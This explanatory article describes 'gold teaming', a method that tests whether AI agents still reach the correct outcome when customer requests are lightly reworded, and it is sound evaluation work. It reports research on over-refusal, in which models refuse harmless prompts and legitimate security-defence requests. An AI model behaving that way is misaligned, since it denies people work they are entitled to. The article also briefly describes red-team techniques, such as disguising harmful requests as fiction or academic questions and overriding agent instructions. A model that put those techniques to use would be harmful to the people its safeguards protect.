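# Gold teaming: testing whether an AI agent still does its job when ordinary inputs change slightly

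## What gold teaming is and how a test is run

An AI agent is a language model set up to do a particular job, often with software tools it can call over several steps. A shop's agent may read a customer's complaint, look up the order and decide on a refund; an airline's may answer questions about baggage. In gold teaming, a tester takes requests for which the team has already settled the correct outcome, changes each one slightly without altering what the customer wants, and records which changes make the agent fail. For example, the shop's agent might refund a customer who writes that her kettle arrived cracked, but refuse another who writes that her "ketle arived crakced". Such misspellings are ordinary, and the shop would want to find this failure before a customer does.

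Before a gold teaming test can be run, someone must decide what the agent's job is, and good examples alone are not enough to define it. Steven Willmott is chief executive of Safe Intelligence, a London company that makes testing tools for machine learning. His conference talk, *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With a Brain the Size of a Planet* (Willmott, 2026), listed what else the description should include: rules (no discount above ten per cent, no refund more than thirty days after purchase), the vocabulary of the business, specialist knowledge of which terms are interchangeable, the rights of different users, and the amount of disturbance under which the agent must still work. Gold teaming tests this last requirement, which Willmott models on computer vision. A system that finds the runway in a clear picture must also find it at sunset or in fog, and somebody has to decide how much fog.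 For an agent that deals with customers, somebody has to decide how many typing mistakes it must tolerate and how often a customer should have to rephrase before getting a useful answer.

Gold teaming tests an agent on a sample of inputs, which gives weaker assurance than proof. Safe Intelligence began with formal verification, a family of mathematical techniques for checking how a model behaves over a whole region of inputs at once. Imperial College London's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* explains that, for an autopilot, formal verification covers all the lighting changes a sunset could create, while an ordinary test would try one particular sunset. Formal verification requires access to the model itself, which a team building an agent on somebody else's language model seldom has. The range of inputs is also a problem. In *Spec27*, replying to a commenter on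 the launch page of the company's agent-testing product, Willmott called the space of possible inputs infinite and not necessarily continuous, so a tiny change in wording may produce a massive change in the answer. Testers can therefore learn only how the agent handles the variations they try. An agent that passes a thousand of them may still fail the next, and Willmott concedes that this also applies to rules containing the word "never".

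### Where the name comes from

The name "gold teaming" belongs to Spec27, the product Willmott was launching. Spec27's documentation page *Gold Team Testing* uses it for tests of whether an agent stays correct when real users phrase valid questions in different ways. Safe Intelligence makes Spec27, according to the company profile published beside *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* (2026), a talk by Cichra, who works there. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, founded the company in 2021. It released its product for language models on 9 April 2026, the day before Willmott's talk, based on his remarks and the conference schedule from AI Engineer (2026).

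The name seems to be rarely used in this sense outside the company's own material, but the practice is fairly common under other names. Researchers use "natural robustness" for a model's ability to withstand the variation of ordinary use, and "prompt sensitivity" for how much its score changes with the wording of the question. LatticeFlow, another company that evaluates AI systems, calls the property "text robustness". *FLUKE* (2025), a research framework, tests language models using "systematic minimal variations of test data". Gold teaming could be defined the same way, with the added condition that the system being tested has a job to do.

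Gold teaming resembles metamorphic testing, an older method in software engineering. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check a program that computes sines, because sin(x) and sin(π − x) should be equal. A metamorphic relation is a rule like this one for how the output should or should not change when the input changes in a given way. Gold teaming uses a very simple relation, that the outcome should stay the same when the wording changes but the goal doesn't, and also checks the outcome against an answer key.

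"Gold team" has different meanings in other fields. In bid writing, Shipley's *Proposal Writer Playbook* uses "Gold Team" for the review that authorises a finished proposal for submission. The *ART Gold Teaming Guide* (2026), the Dutch central bank's guide to cyber exercises in the financial sector, uses it for the board or crisis management team with ultimate responsibility for handling a crisis. The colour was presumably chosen here to match red teaming, which tests whether an attacker can push an agent into behaviour it should refuse or avoid.

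### The steps of a test

A test starts from known cases, each with an input, such as a customer's message, and the outcome that the team has agreed is correct. Spec27's *Quickstart* also allows for a category, which is used to sort the results, and recommends a small, focused set of representative examples for a first project. Agreement about the outcome matters more than the number of cases. If two experienced employees would decide a refund claim differently, an agent that fails the case may only have made the same decision as one of them.

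The tester then connects the agent, which in Spec27 takes a few lines of code. The code sends the message to the agent's address, waits for the reply, and returns whatever the tester wants scored. This requires no access to the model or the agent's inner workings, so a company can test an agent it bought from someone else. But the test can only score what the code returns. An agent that answers "approved" and then pays the wrong account would pass the test unless the code also returned a record of the payment.

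The team next runs the agent on every case in its original form. The share of cases the agent passes is its clean success rate. This run is necessary because failure on a misspelt request is evidence about spelling only if the agent could handle the same request spelt correctly.

The tester now applies perturbations, which are rules for changing an input, such as "add three typing mistakes" or "say the same thing in other words". Each changed input is a variant. This invented customer request will illustrate the main kinds of perturbation: "I bought a kettle from you 12 days ago and it arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?"

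| Kind of change | The request afterwards |
|---|---|
| Typos | I bougth a kettle from you 12 days ago and it arived cracked. Can I have my mony back? |
| Paraphrase | The kettle I ordered 12 days ago came with a crack in it, so I would like a refund. |
| Texting style | hi got a kettle off u 12 days ago n it came cracked, can i get a refund |
| Extra context | I bought a kettle from you 12 days ago and it arrived cracked. The toaster I got from you in the spring still works beautifully. Can I have my money back? |
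| Reordering | Can I have my money back? I bought a kettle from you 12 days ago and it arrived cracked. |

Spec27 also suggests adding stray spaces, using a professional register, and imitating the phrasing of people who write in a second language. *FLUKE* includes changes ranging from spelling to dialect. All such changes have to preserve the customer's goal, and this needs checking because a careless paraphrase can change what the customer is asking.

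Which kinds of change to test depends on the agent's job. *FLUKE* covers six language tasks, four of classification and two of generation, and found that some changes were critical for one task and irrelevant for another. A team therefore can't assume that a change that was harmless in someone else's tests will be harmless in its own. It can choose changes by looking at what its own customers send. It may also help to apply one kind of change at a time, at least at first. Spec27 permits several at once, and real messages combine them, but when a variant that is misspelt, rambling and upside down fails, the tester has three possible causes to investigate.

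The tester gives the agent the variants under the same conditions as the first run, with the same model version, instructions and tools, and compares each reply with the expected outcome of the original case. Comparing the two replies with each other would be less work, and it is how a metamorphic test can work without an answer key, but it doesn't show whether the replies are correct. In LatticeFlow's example of robustness, the agent answers "Paris" to both a clean and a garbled question about the capital of France. If the tester checked only that the replies agreed, an agent that answered "Lyon" both times would also pass, because it would be consistent but wrong.

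When a known case passes in its original form but fails as a variant, the tester records a flip, so one case with five variants can flip up to five times. The list of flips is the most useful result of the test because each entry pairs a request that worked with a nearly identical one that failed, and a person can compare the two. Spec27 recommends fixing the agent's instructions or logic for the categories that fail, tightening the format of its replies, giving it better tools or better access to reference material, or splitting a broad test into narrower ones so that the next failure is easier to diagnose.

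The team then runs the same test again. Spec27 rightly emphasizes this repeatability, since changing the model or rewriting an instruction can quietly break something that used to work. Spec27's *Mental Model* describes how a team can save the test's recipe and apply it to several agents or to successive versions of one. But if a team keeps fixing its agent against the same hundred messages, the agent will get very good at those messages and not necessarily at others. It is therefore wise to set aside some cases that nobody has used for repairs.

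### Deciding whether a reply passes

There are three usual ways to define a "pass", and Spec27's *Evaluation Methods* explains when to use each.

Strict equality, or exact match, counts a reply as correct only if it is identical to the expected one. It suits jobs with a single right output, such as copying an order number out of an email. It is easy to run, and anyone can repeat it and get the same result. But it also fails replies for trivial differences. If the expected reply is "approve", then "Approve." fails because of its capital letter and full stop. This can be a particular problem in gold teaming. A customer who writes in texting style may get a chattier reply with exactly the right content, and a strict comparison would count this as a flip even though the customer would not.

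A looser check accepts any output from a short list of permitted values. It suits agents that must choose among fixed labels or named actions, and stable facts that a company allows to be worded in a few approved ways. It does not work when there are too many acceptable answers to list. Spec27 gives the example of a support agent that sorts refund requests into approve, deny and needs_review. If the tester accepted any of those labels on every request, the test would show only that the agent answers in the correct format. Each case must therefore also record which label is right, or which two if the company would be equally satisfied with denying a doubtful claim or referring it to staff.

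Many jobs have no such list. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluations hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, describes open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses, often in fields where objective grading criteria are hard to define. It notes that evaluators often grade them with a rubric, a written set of criteria. The grader can be a person, but is now more often a judge, another language model that decides whether the output is acceptable. *Judges*, a page in the documentation of the French AI developer Mistral, includes a minimal example. The program gives a model the user's request and the agent's answer, tells it to act as a strict grader, and asks for a whole number from 0 to 5 for how helpful and on-topic the answer is.

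To use that design for gold teaming, a tester would have to give the judge the expected outcome, because a helpful, on-topic reply can still grant a refund that the rules forbid. The tester would also have to set a pass mark, because a flip is a change from pass to fail, and a drop from 5 to 4 may or may not be one. The choice of pass mark will affect how fragile the agent looks. Spec27's *Judges* reserves the method for outputs that neither string matching nor a fixed list can evaluate reliably. Its results can include the judge's explanation and a record of votes as well as the score, which can help the tester challenge a score. This is useful because the judge is also a language model and has weaknesses of the same general kind as the agent under test.

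Spec27 advises teams to start gold teaming with checks for strict equality or permitted values, and to add a judge as the job becomes more open-ended. A team can often reduce how much the judge has to assess by redesigning the agent's output. If the refund agent ends every letter to a customer with one of its three labels, the tester can check the decision by exact match and leave only the letter to a judge.

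### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A shop tests a refund classifier, an agent that reads a customer's message and returns approve, deny or needs_review. The team has 100 messages, each with one known correct label, and makes five variants of each, one for every kind of change in the table above, for a total of 500 variants.

The agent passes 92 of the originals, so its clean success rate is 92%. It fails 23 of the 460 variants of those 92 cases.

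| Kind of change | Variants of the 92 passed cases | Failures | Share failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra context | 92 | 12 | 13.0% |
| Texting style | 92 | 4 | 4.3% |
| Paraphrase | 92 | 3 | 3.3% |
| Typos | 92 | 2 | 2.2% |
| Reordering | 92 | 2 | 2.2% |
| All kinds | 460 | 23 | 5.0% |

The other 40 variants come from the 8 cases that the agent failed in their original form, and the agent passes 6 of them. It therefore passes 437 + 6 = 443 of the 500 variants, a perturbed success rate of 88.6%.

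The 23 flips fall on 15 different cases. That leaves 92 − 15 = 77 cases that the agent passed in the original form and in every variant, for an all-variants success rate of 77%. Formally, let c be 1 if the agent passes a case in its original form and 0 if it does not, and define v₁ to v₅ the same way for the five variants. The all-variants success rate is the average of c × v₁ × v₂ × v₃ × v₄ × v₅ over all cases, so a case counts as 0 if the agent fails any version of it. Spec27 reports this figure as robust accuracy, beside a clean accuracy that corresponds to the 92%. A reader who sees "robust accuracy" elsewhere should check which calculation it refers to, because the two possible calculations differ by more than eleven points here.

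The 92% measures how well the agent handles tidy messages, and most teams already have this figure. The 8 failures are requests the agent gets wrong before anyone has altered them, and they probably need fixing first.

The 88.6% is the success rate to expect if customers sent these requests in the five altered forms in equal proportions. No shop's customers do that, so the breakdown by kind is more useful than the total. The 13% in the top row is a concern for a shop whose customers ramble, but less so for one whose customers only mistype. The drop from 92% to 88.6% also understates how many results changed. If the variants had made no difference, the agent would have passed 460 of the 500. It failed 23 of those and passed 6 of the others, a net loss of 17, or 3.4 points. The result therefore changed on 29 variants, though the wording may not have caused every change, since an agent can answer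 the same message differently on two occasions.

The 77% measures consistency. For 15 of the 100 claims, the agent gave the right decision to the original message and the wrong one to at least one rewording, so two customers with the same cracked kettle could get different treatment. A regulator, or a shop that has to answer complaints, may care more about this than about the average. The figure depends on how many variants the tester tries, because each additional variant can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If each variant of a passed case failed independently 5% of the time, the all-variants rate would fall to about 71% with five variants (0.92 × 0.95⁵) and about 55% with ten, even though the agent had not changed. Two teams can compare their figures only if they applied the same changes to the same cases.

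The invented agent scores 77 rather than 71 because some requests fail in more than one form. The twelve failures from extra context must come from twelve different cases, since each case has only one variant of that kind, and the other eleven flips add only three more cases. The team therefore has fifteen requests to read and can start with those twelve. It might find, for instance, that the added sentences mention another purchase and that the agent applied the thirty-day limit to the toaster. The other rows show only two, two, three and four failures, which are too few to conclude that texting style is harder for the agent than typos.

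If the 100 cases are a random draw from the requests the shop receives, a conventional 95% interval around the 77% all-variants rate runs from roughly 68% to 84%. That rate also depends on how the flips cluster within cases, which matters to anyone choosing between agents. With the failures in the table unchanged, the 23 flips could have fallen on as few as 12 cases or as many as 23, giving an all-variants rate between 80% and 69%. The clean and perturbed rates would have stayed at 92% and 88.6%.

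## The case for testing ordinary variation separately from attacks

The simplest argument for gold teaming is that most customers are not attackers, and an agent can fail them without anyone trying to make it fail. Spec27 therefore treats gold teaming as a test of quality and leaves the search for harmful behaviour to a red team test. A company may need both tests, or just one with a wider range of inputs, depending on how much gold teaming and red teaming overlap.

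### Gold and red teaming compared

A red team test starts with a request the agent should refuse. In Spec27's *Red Team Testing*, the tester disguises the request, perhaps as a scene in a story or a question from an academic, and checks whether the agent still refuses. The procedure is otherwise much like gold teaming.

| | Gold teaming | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who is typing | A customer with a valid request | Someone who wants what the agent should refuse |
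| What the change preserves | The legitimate goal | The harmful goal |
| What counts as failure | The agent stops doing its job | The agent complies |
| Usual scoring | Exact match or permitted values, with a judge for open-ended replies | A judge |
| Usual repairs | Clearer instructions, better tools, tighter reply formats | Stricter policies, narrower access to tools, more refusal training |

The same technique can serve both kinds of test. Suppose the shop's tester has a rule that rewrites any message in texting style. She can apply it to the request about the cracked kettle to check that the agent still gives a refund, or to "Tell me the home address of the customer who placed order 4417" to check that it still refuses. In both cases the right outcome stays the same when the wording changes, but only the first request is one the agent should help with.

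Gold team and red team tests are very similar in Spec27's software. Each test is labeled Gold Team or Red Team, and a user can attach "attack methods" to either kind. The sample project in Spec27's *Onboarding example* runs a red team test called Security and a gold team test called Robustness on the same agent, both with automatically generated adversarial datasets and a judge. The label still matters because a refusal counts as a success in a red team test but a failure in a gold team test.

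Gold team and red team tests are scored in more similar ways than the table shows. Spec27 expects red team tests to need a judge to decide whether a partial refusal revealed anything harmful. But *Red teaming conversational AI agents* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that Parloa, a company that supplies customer service agents, uses fixed rules wherever a rule is enough. For example, a program can check whether the agent opened an account before verifying the caller's identity, without judging the caller's intent. Red teamers also compare results before and after a change, as gold teamers do. MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap" between a model's safety score under normal conditions and its score under attack.

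The repairs for attacks and for ordinary variation differ more, and they can conflict. IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* suggests, among other defences, restricting the languages an agent accepts, limiting the length of messages and filtering out apparent attacks. Each of these could shut out an honest customer, such as one who writes partly in Polish or tells the whole history of the kettle. A team that has just strengthened its defences has good reason to rerun its gold tests, even though the agent's job hasn't changed.

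### CheckList, an earlier method

Researchers were testing for ordinary variation before companies began deploying agents based on language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing programs that process language. The paper lists "worst-case security issues" among the problems that CheckList could not directly address, so the method belongs with gold teaming rather than with testing for attacks.

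One of CheckList's three types of test, the minimum functionality test, uses very simple cases with known answers. One such test checked whether programs that sort opinions into positive, neutral and negative would wrongly label sentences like "The food is not poor" as negative. Google's commercial program got 54.2% of the sentences wrong.

In an invariance test, as in gold teaming, the tester changes the input in a way that should not change the answer. Like other metamorphic tests, an invariance test needs no answer key. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets about airlines, and the output of commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon changed for between 5.6% and 10.4% of the tweets.

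In a directional expectation test, the tester knows which way the answer should move, or at least which way it should not. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the program rate the tweet as more positive, but negative phrases like this raised the rating from Google's program 34.6% of the time.

The percentages are for programs from 2019 and are no guide to current agents, but the directional test is still a useful addition to gold teaming. If the tester changes "12 days ago" to "45 days ago" in the kettle request, the shop's agent should refuse the refund. An agent that approves any polite message about a kettle would pass every goal-preserving variant of this case but fail the directional test.

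Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether the method helps testers. They spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial programs, which had already been through public benchmarks, in-house tests and many rounds of repairs. The team came up with roughly 30 tests, had time to implement about 20, and found many bugs it had not known about. The study had no comparison group, so the result may be partly due to the team spending five hours concentrating on finding bugs, rather than to the method.

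A second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience in the field each spent two hours looking for faults in a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated as at least worth investigating. Six others, who had a list of linguistic capabilities to test, found 5.5, and the remaining six, who also had tools for generating cases from templates, found 6.2. This is decent evidence that people find more faults when they test systematically. But because time was short, all eighteen wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study provides no direct evidence about invariance tests, the type closest to gold teaming.

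### IBM's two metrics

IBM scores robustness to ordinary variation separately from robustness to attacks. Its *Natural Robustness metric* covers paraphrases, typos and changes in punctuation or capital letters, and excludes deliberately harmful changes. The software samples test inputs (five by default), generates several variants of each, and compares the reply to each variant with the reply to the original. Five inputs are enough to try out the software but far too few to estimate a failure rate of a few per cent.

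The published definition also contradicts itself. IBM defines the score as the share of variants that change the reply, but says a score close to 1 indicates a stable model. If 3 of 30 variants change the reply, the formula gives 0.1, whereas on a scale where 1 means stable the score would be 0.9. A user needs to know which one the software computes before setting a threshold.

For the adversarial metric, the software sends known attacks and searches the replies for phrases that indicate a refusal. IBM acknowledges that this can underrate a model that responds to an attack with a clarifying question or a change of subject. It would also give a perfect score to a model that answered every message with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", provided the phrase was on the list. That model would get a perfect natural robustness score on the described scale too, because it would give the same reply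 to a misspelt request as to the original. Neither metric would expose the problem, because neither uses an answer key. A gold teaming test that included refunds the agent should approve would expose it on the first run, before anyone had altered a message.

The adversarial metric applies to prompt templates, the fixed text into which a program inserts each request. IBM has a separate tool for agents. According to IBM's *LLM agent vulnerability testing*, it simulates attacks such as trying to override the agent's instructions.

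### The argument from frequency

An ordinary failure usually costs less than a successful attack, but ordinary failures may be so much more common that they cost more in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's agent receives 100,000 ordinary requests a month and fails 2% of them because of how the customer worded them. Suppose it also faces 10 attacks a month, and 30% succeed. The shop then has 2,000 ordinary failures and 3 successful attacks. For the total losses to be equal, the average successful attack would have to cost about 667 times as much as the average ordinary failure.

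Whether that is plausible depends on the business. If an ordinary failure costs £5 in staff time, because somebody has to sort it out when the customer rings up, the average successful attack would have to cost about £3,300. A shop whose agent can only grant refunds of up to £100 may never suffer such an attack. A bank easily could, and so could a shop whose agent can read the whole customer database.

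The 2% is the share of altered messages that fail in a gold teaming test, and many real messages are already tidy. If only a fifth of the shop's customers write in the ways the test imitates, a 2% flip rate produces 400 failures, and the break-even multiple drops to 133. The shop can partly measure how many of its customers write in these ways. For instance, IBM's *Question robustness metric* gives the percentage of questions reaching a model that contain English spelling errors.

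The number of attacks is harder to estimate because a successful attack can attract more attempts. Someone who discovers how to get free refunds may well publish the method, whereas a customer who loses a refund over a typo won't lead others to make the same typo. If attempts rise from 10 to 1,000, 300 attacks succeed and the original multiple falls from 667 to below 7. An average from quiet months is therefore a poor estimate for a month when this happens.

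There seems to be little published evidence on how the risk from ordinary failures compares with the risk from attacks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that most of the risk to organisations currently comes from insufficient capability. But they offer this as a reason for their choice of subject, not as a measurement, and they compare unreliable AI with AI that deceives people, not with outside attackers. The argument from frequency justifies testing for ordinary failures, but it doesn't show that they deserve more of the budget than attacks.

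### Whether one result predicts the other

How well an agent handles ordinary variation is weak evidence of how well it will handle attacks, and vice versa. An agent that obeys every instruction, however badly spelt, will do well in gold teaming but will also give a customer's address to anyone who asks. An agent that treats odd wording as a sign of manipulation may withstand attacks but turn away a customer who writes in texting style. Researchers call this second problem over-refusal, which means rejecting legitimate requests, often because they resemble ones the system should refuse.

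Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 openly available language models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. Two language models, both also among the 21, classified the replies. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a benchmark with harmless prompts that look dangerous:

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
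|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032), and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. This is a little too strong, because with 21 models a conventional 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Their harmless prompts also concerned sensitive subjects, and models may respond differently to a misspelt refund claim. But the four models in the table are enough to show that a model can make either kind of error with or without making the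 other.

Comparing models doesn't show what happens when a company strengthens the safeguards on one of them. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports that most safety-trained models refuse more harmless requests as their safety improves. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents examples of refusals, which can make them safer, and then set them regular tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the regular tasks without the examples and 14.8% after seeing twenty. The effect varied a great deal, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate rose only from zero to 0.8% with the same number of examples.

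*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that over-refusal arises in training. The harmful requests that teach a model to refuse also contain harmless wording, such as "Can you help me", and the model can learn to associate that wording with refusal too. In support, the researchers found that the harmless queries a model rejected were closer to such wording in the model's internal representation than the ones it answered.

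Over-refusal also affects people doing real work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students made while defending computer systems in an official competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes evasive answers and answers too general to be useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers classed as safety-focused, refused 19.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. The three models tested date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

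One of their comparisons comes close to a gold teaming test. Some students mentioned that they had permission, for instance by writing "I'm on the blue team", and the models refused 21.8% of these requests. When the researchers rephrased the refused requests to remove these statements, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of the drop may have come from asking again. But if the rest came from removing the statements, an honest and relevant remark made the models less helpful, possibly because attackers often make the same claim. A red team would be unlikely to report this as a fault, since it would see suspicion of such claims as a strength.

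Stronger safeguards need not reject many harmless requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that one method of strengthening a model's safety often made it reject 10% or more of harmless queries, while the paper's own method kept the rate near zero. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compared two versions of a safeguard that screens conversations. The earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic, and the newer one flagged 0.05% in a trial on such traffic. At 100,000 requests a month, those rates amount to 380 and 50 requests, though some of them presumably deserved refusal. In both papers, the researchers were evaluating their own methods.

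### Whether the boundary is artificial

Some practitioners see no need for a separate name or test because they already count ordinary mistakes as part of red teaming. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* includes "benign misuse", in which a well-intentioned user accidentally gets a biased, inaccurate or harmful result. Its example is a user who means to ask about "Acme Inc." but types "Acme Kinc". Deutsch's definition covers input that is malicious, manipulative or "simply weird". OpenAI's *Red teaming* separates red teaming from evals, which measure whether a system behaves as intended, but puts "unexpected inputs" under red teaming.

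This objection has some historical support. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces represented the enemy. They argue that red teaming grew into a broad practice of questioning assumptions, and that people in cybersecurity and AI then narrowed it to attacks. In their view, a red team should ask whether a system works for people's interests as well as whether it could work against them. Gold teaming would fit within this broader definition because it addresses the first question.

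The tests also overlap. Parloa's testers look for bias by running pairs of conversations that differ only in what they imply about the customer, such as age or ethnic background. CheckList would class this as an invariance test. Parloa also tests how its agents respond to false statements, such as "Your company has a 90-day grace period, right?" The caller may be lying or may have misread the website. The agent can't tell which, but a polite correction is the right response in either case.

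These examples show that it is better to divide tests by the expected outcome than by the supposed motive of the person typing. For every request, somebody has to decide whether the agent should help or refuse, and a score that mixes the two kinds is hard to interpret. If half the requests in a test are legitimate and half are harmful, an agent that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does an agent that agrees to everything. A team can call both halves red teaming, as long as it reports them separately.

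Attacks may also crowd out ordinary variation when one exercise covers both. Despite his broad definition, Deutsch describes the output of a typical engagement as 1,000 to 1,500 or more "adversarial conversations". Parloa then ranks the faults by severity, with leaking personal data as critical, contradicting the company's reference material as medium, and poor handling of unusual cases as low. This order is sensible for deciding whether an agent is safe to launch, but it doesn't account for how often each fault occurs. A refund agent's trouble handling texting style would probably rank near the bottom, even at a shop where half the customers write that way.

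## The case for searching for the most damaging small change

The refund classifier in the worked example was tested on five variants of each message, but customers can word a complaint about a cracked kettle in thousands of ways. Some testers therefore want to search the inputs close to each known case for one that makes the agent fail. They think handling five typical rewordings correctly is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because the failures that matter may be rare and a small sample would usually miss them.

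### Average and worst-case success

Suppose the shop's tester allows 1,000 variants of the kettle request and the agent fails 20 of them. The agent's average success on this case is 98%, but its worst-case success is zero because it fails at least one allowed variant. A tester who picks five of the 1,000 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

Let A be the set of allowed variants of a case, including the original, and let p(v) be 1 if the agent passes variant v and 0 if it fails. Average success is the mean of p(v) over A, and worst-case success is the minimum. A test's score is the mean of either quantity over all its cases. The all-variants success rate in the worked example is an optimistic estimate of worst-case success, since the agent may fail an allowed variant that nobody tried.

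Average and worst-case scores can be far apart. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on 1,000 sentences that it had to label as positive or negative. They made at least 100 misspelt variants of each sentence, using a version of the typo test meant to simulate an attacker. The model labelled 95.3% of the original sentences correctly. At the lightest of seven levels of misspelling, its average success was 90.1%, but its worst-case success was only 35.5%. At the next level, the scores were 84.5% and 13.5%. The model is too old for these figures to be strong evidence about current agents, but they show that a model can have a high average score and still fail on at least one variant of most sentences.

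*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found little support for replacing the search with a list of wordings known to cause trouble. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a benchmark, had people check that the paraphrases were fluent and kept the meaning, and gave all eleven wordings to seven models. A judge compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.2% on average, but 9.4% when only its worst wording of each request counted. Some of that gap is probably noise, because the lowest of eleven variable scores will be below the average even if wording makes no difference. Almost no wording was the worst for all seven models, and the researchers could not predict a model's worst wording from its internal state. If these results hold for current models, a tester has to search each agent afresh.

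### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification aims to establish the worst case without testing each variant. Suppose an image classifier labels a picture "runway", and the tester allows the brightness of every pixel to change by up to 2%. The verifier calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every output the network could produce from the changed pictures. If "runway" remains the top answer throughout that range, no permitted change can alter the answer. If it doesn't, the result may be inconclusive, because the calculated range can be wider than the true one.

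Language is harder to handle this way. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their maximum length, and that a verifier limited to sending inputs and reading outputs may need about as many queries as there are inputs.

Even the small variations of one known case are too many to test in full. The kettle request has 19 words. If each word could stay as it is or be replaced by one of five synonyms, there would be 6¹⁹ versions, or about 609 trillion. Sending them all at a thousand a second would take about 19,000 years.

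A verifier can avoid this enumeration if it has access to the model and a compact mathematical description of the permitted inputs. Another approach is to train the model so that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, models trained this way lose accuracy, and the guarantees cover only very small changes.

Willmott has a commercial interest in an alternative to formal verification, but he writes that his company also spent three years working on the formal verification of machine learning models. He says that techniques developed for images and tables of data carry over poorly to applications built on language models, even when the application has a narrow job. One reason is the sudden jumps in output that he describes. A verifier for images can use the fact that making a pixel very slightly brighter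 usually has a small effect. Text has no equally safe small change, since "I can now use the kettle" and "I can not use the kettle" differ by one letter but the agent should treat them differently.

Verifying language models may still be possible. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a deterministic verifier for them, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) deals with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The field also has an annual contest, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports the 2025 results. But size remains a concern. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) treats the ability to cope with large networks as an essential criterion for any method, but it is referring to networks with millions of parameters, while the language models behind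 agents often have many billions.

Spec27 uses search instead of proof. Willmott says the user chooses from a list of methods for changing inputs, and the software then searches the "adjacent input space" of each case. It keeps the variants near the original by using semantic similarity, a numerical estimate of how close two texts are in meaning. Spec27's *Automated Test Generation* says the new cases may be harder, more varied or "more failure-seeking" than the originals, which remain in the test as a baseline. What a pass means depends partly on the similarity limit and the number of variants the software tries, but neither source gives these figures.

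### How the search works

The simplest method is random sampling. The tester defines the permitted changes, draws perhaps 50 variants of the kettle request at random, and sends them all to the agent. She doesn't use the result of one variant to choose the next. This can waste effort on variants that the agent handles easily, but the share that succeed is a fair estimate of the agent's average success rate over the permitted set.

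Greedy search changes one word at a time and keeps whichever change does the most damage. The tester first removes each word in turn and records how far the agent's confidence in "approve" falls. For example, removing "cracked" might lower it from 0.97 to 0.55 and removing "arrived" might lower it to 0.80, while the other words hardly matter. She first tries replacing "cracked" with "chipped", "damaged" and "split". If "split" lowers the confidence most, she keeps it and moves on to "arrived". When she replaces that with "came", the text says the kettle "came split", the agent switches to needs_review and the search ends. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2025) describes a method of this type that also adjusts its similarity limit during the search.

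Greedy search needs a confidence score, which many agents do not return. The tester could estimate one by sending each version repeatedly and counting the approvals, but this takes many more queries. The search can also miss failures that require two changes together if neither does much damage alone.

A targeted search can miss failures that random changes find, and so give a higher worst-case score. Chen and colleagues compared greedy search with random changes in the typo test described above. At the lightest level, the model labelled 71.7% of the greedy variants correctly, compared with 90.1% of the random ones, so the greedy variants were more damaging on average. But worst-case success was 66.3% under greedy search and 35.5% under random changes, because random changes found a failing variant for many more of the sentences. The researchers suggest that greedy search explored less of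 the space because it changed only the words it had identified as important.

A third method uses another language model to propose the variants. The tester gives this proposer the kettle request, the correct outcome and the permitted kinds of change, and asks for several candidates. She discards any that break the rules and sends the rest to the agent. If the agent passes them all, she shows the proposer the agent's replies and asks for another attempt. For example, the proposer might first add a sentence about a toaster. If the agent approves the refund but mentions the toaster in its reply, the proposer might then move that sentence to the start of the message. The process stops at the first failure or when the tester runs out of tries.

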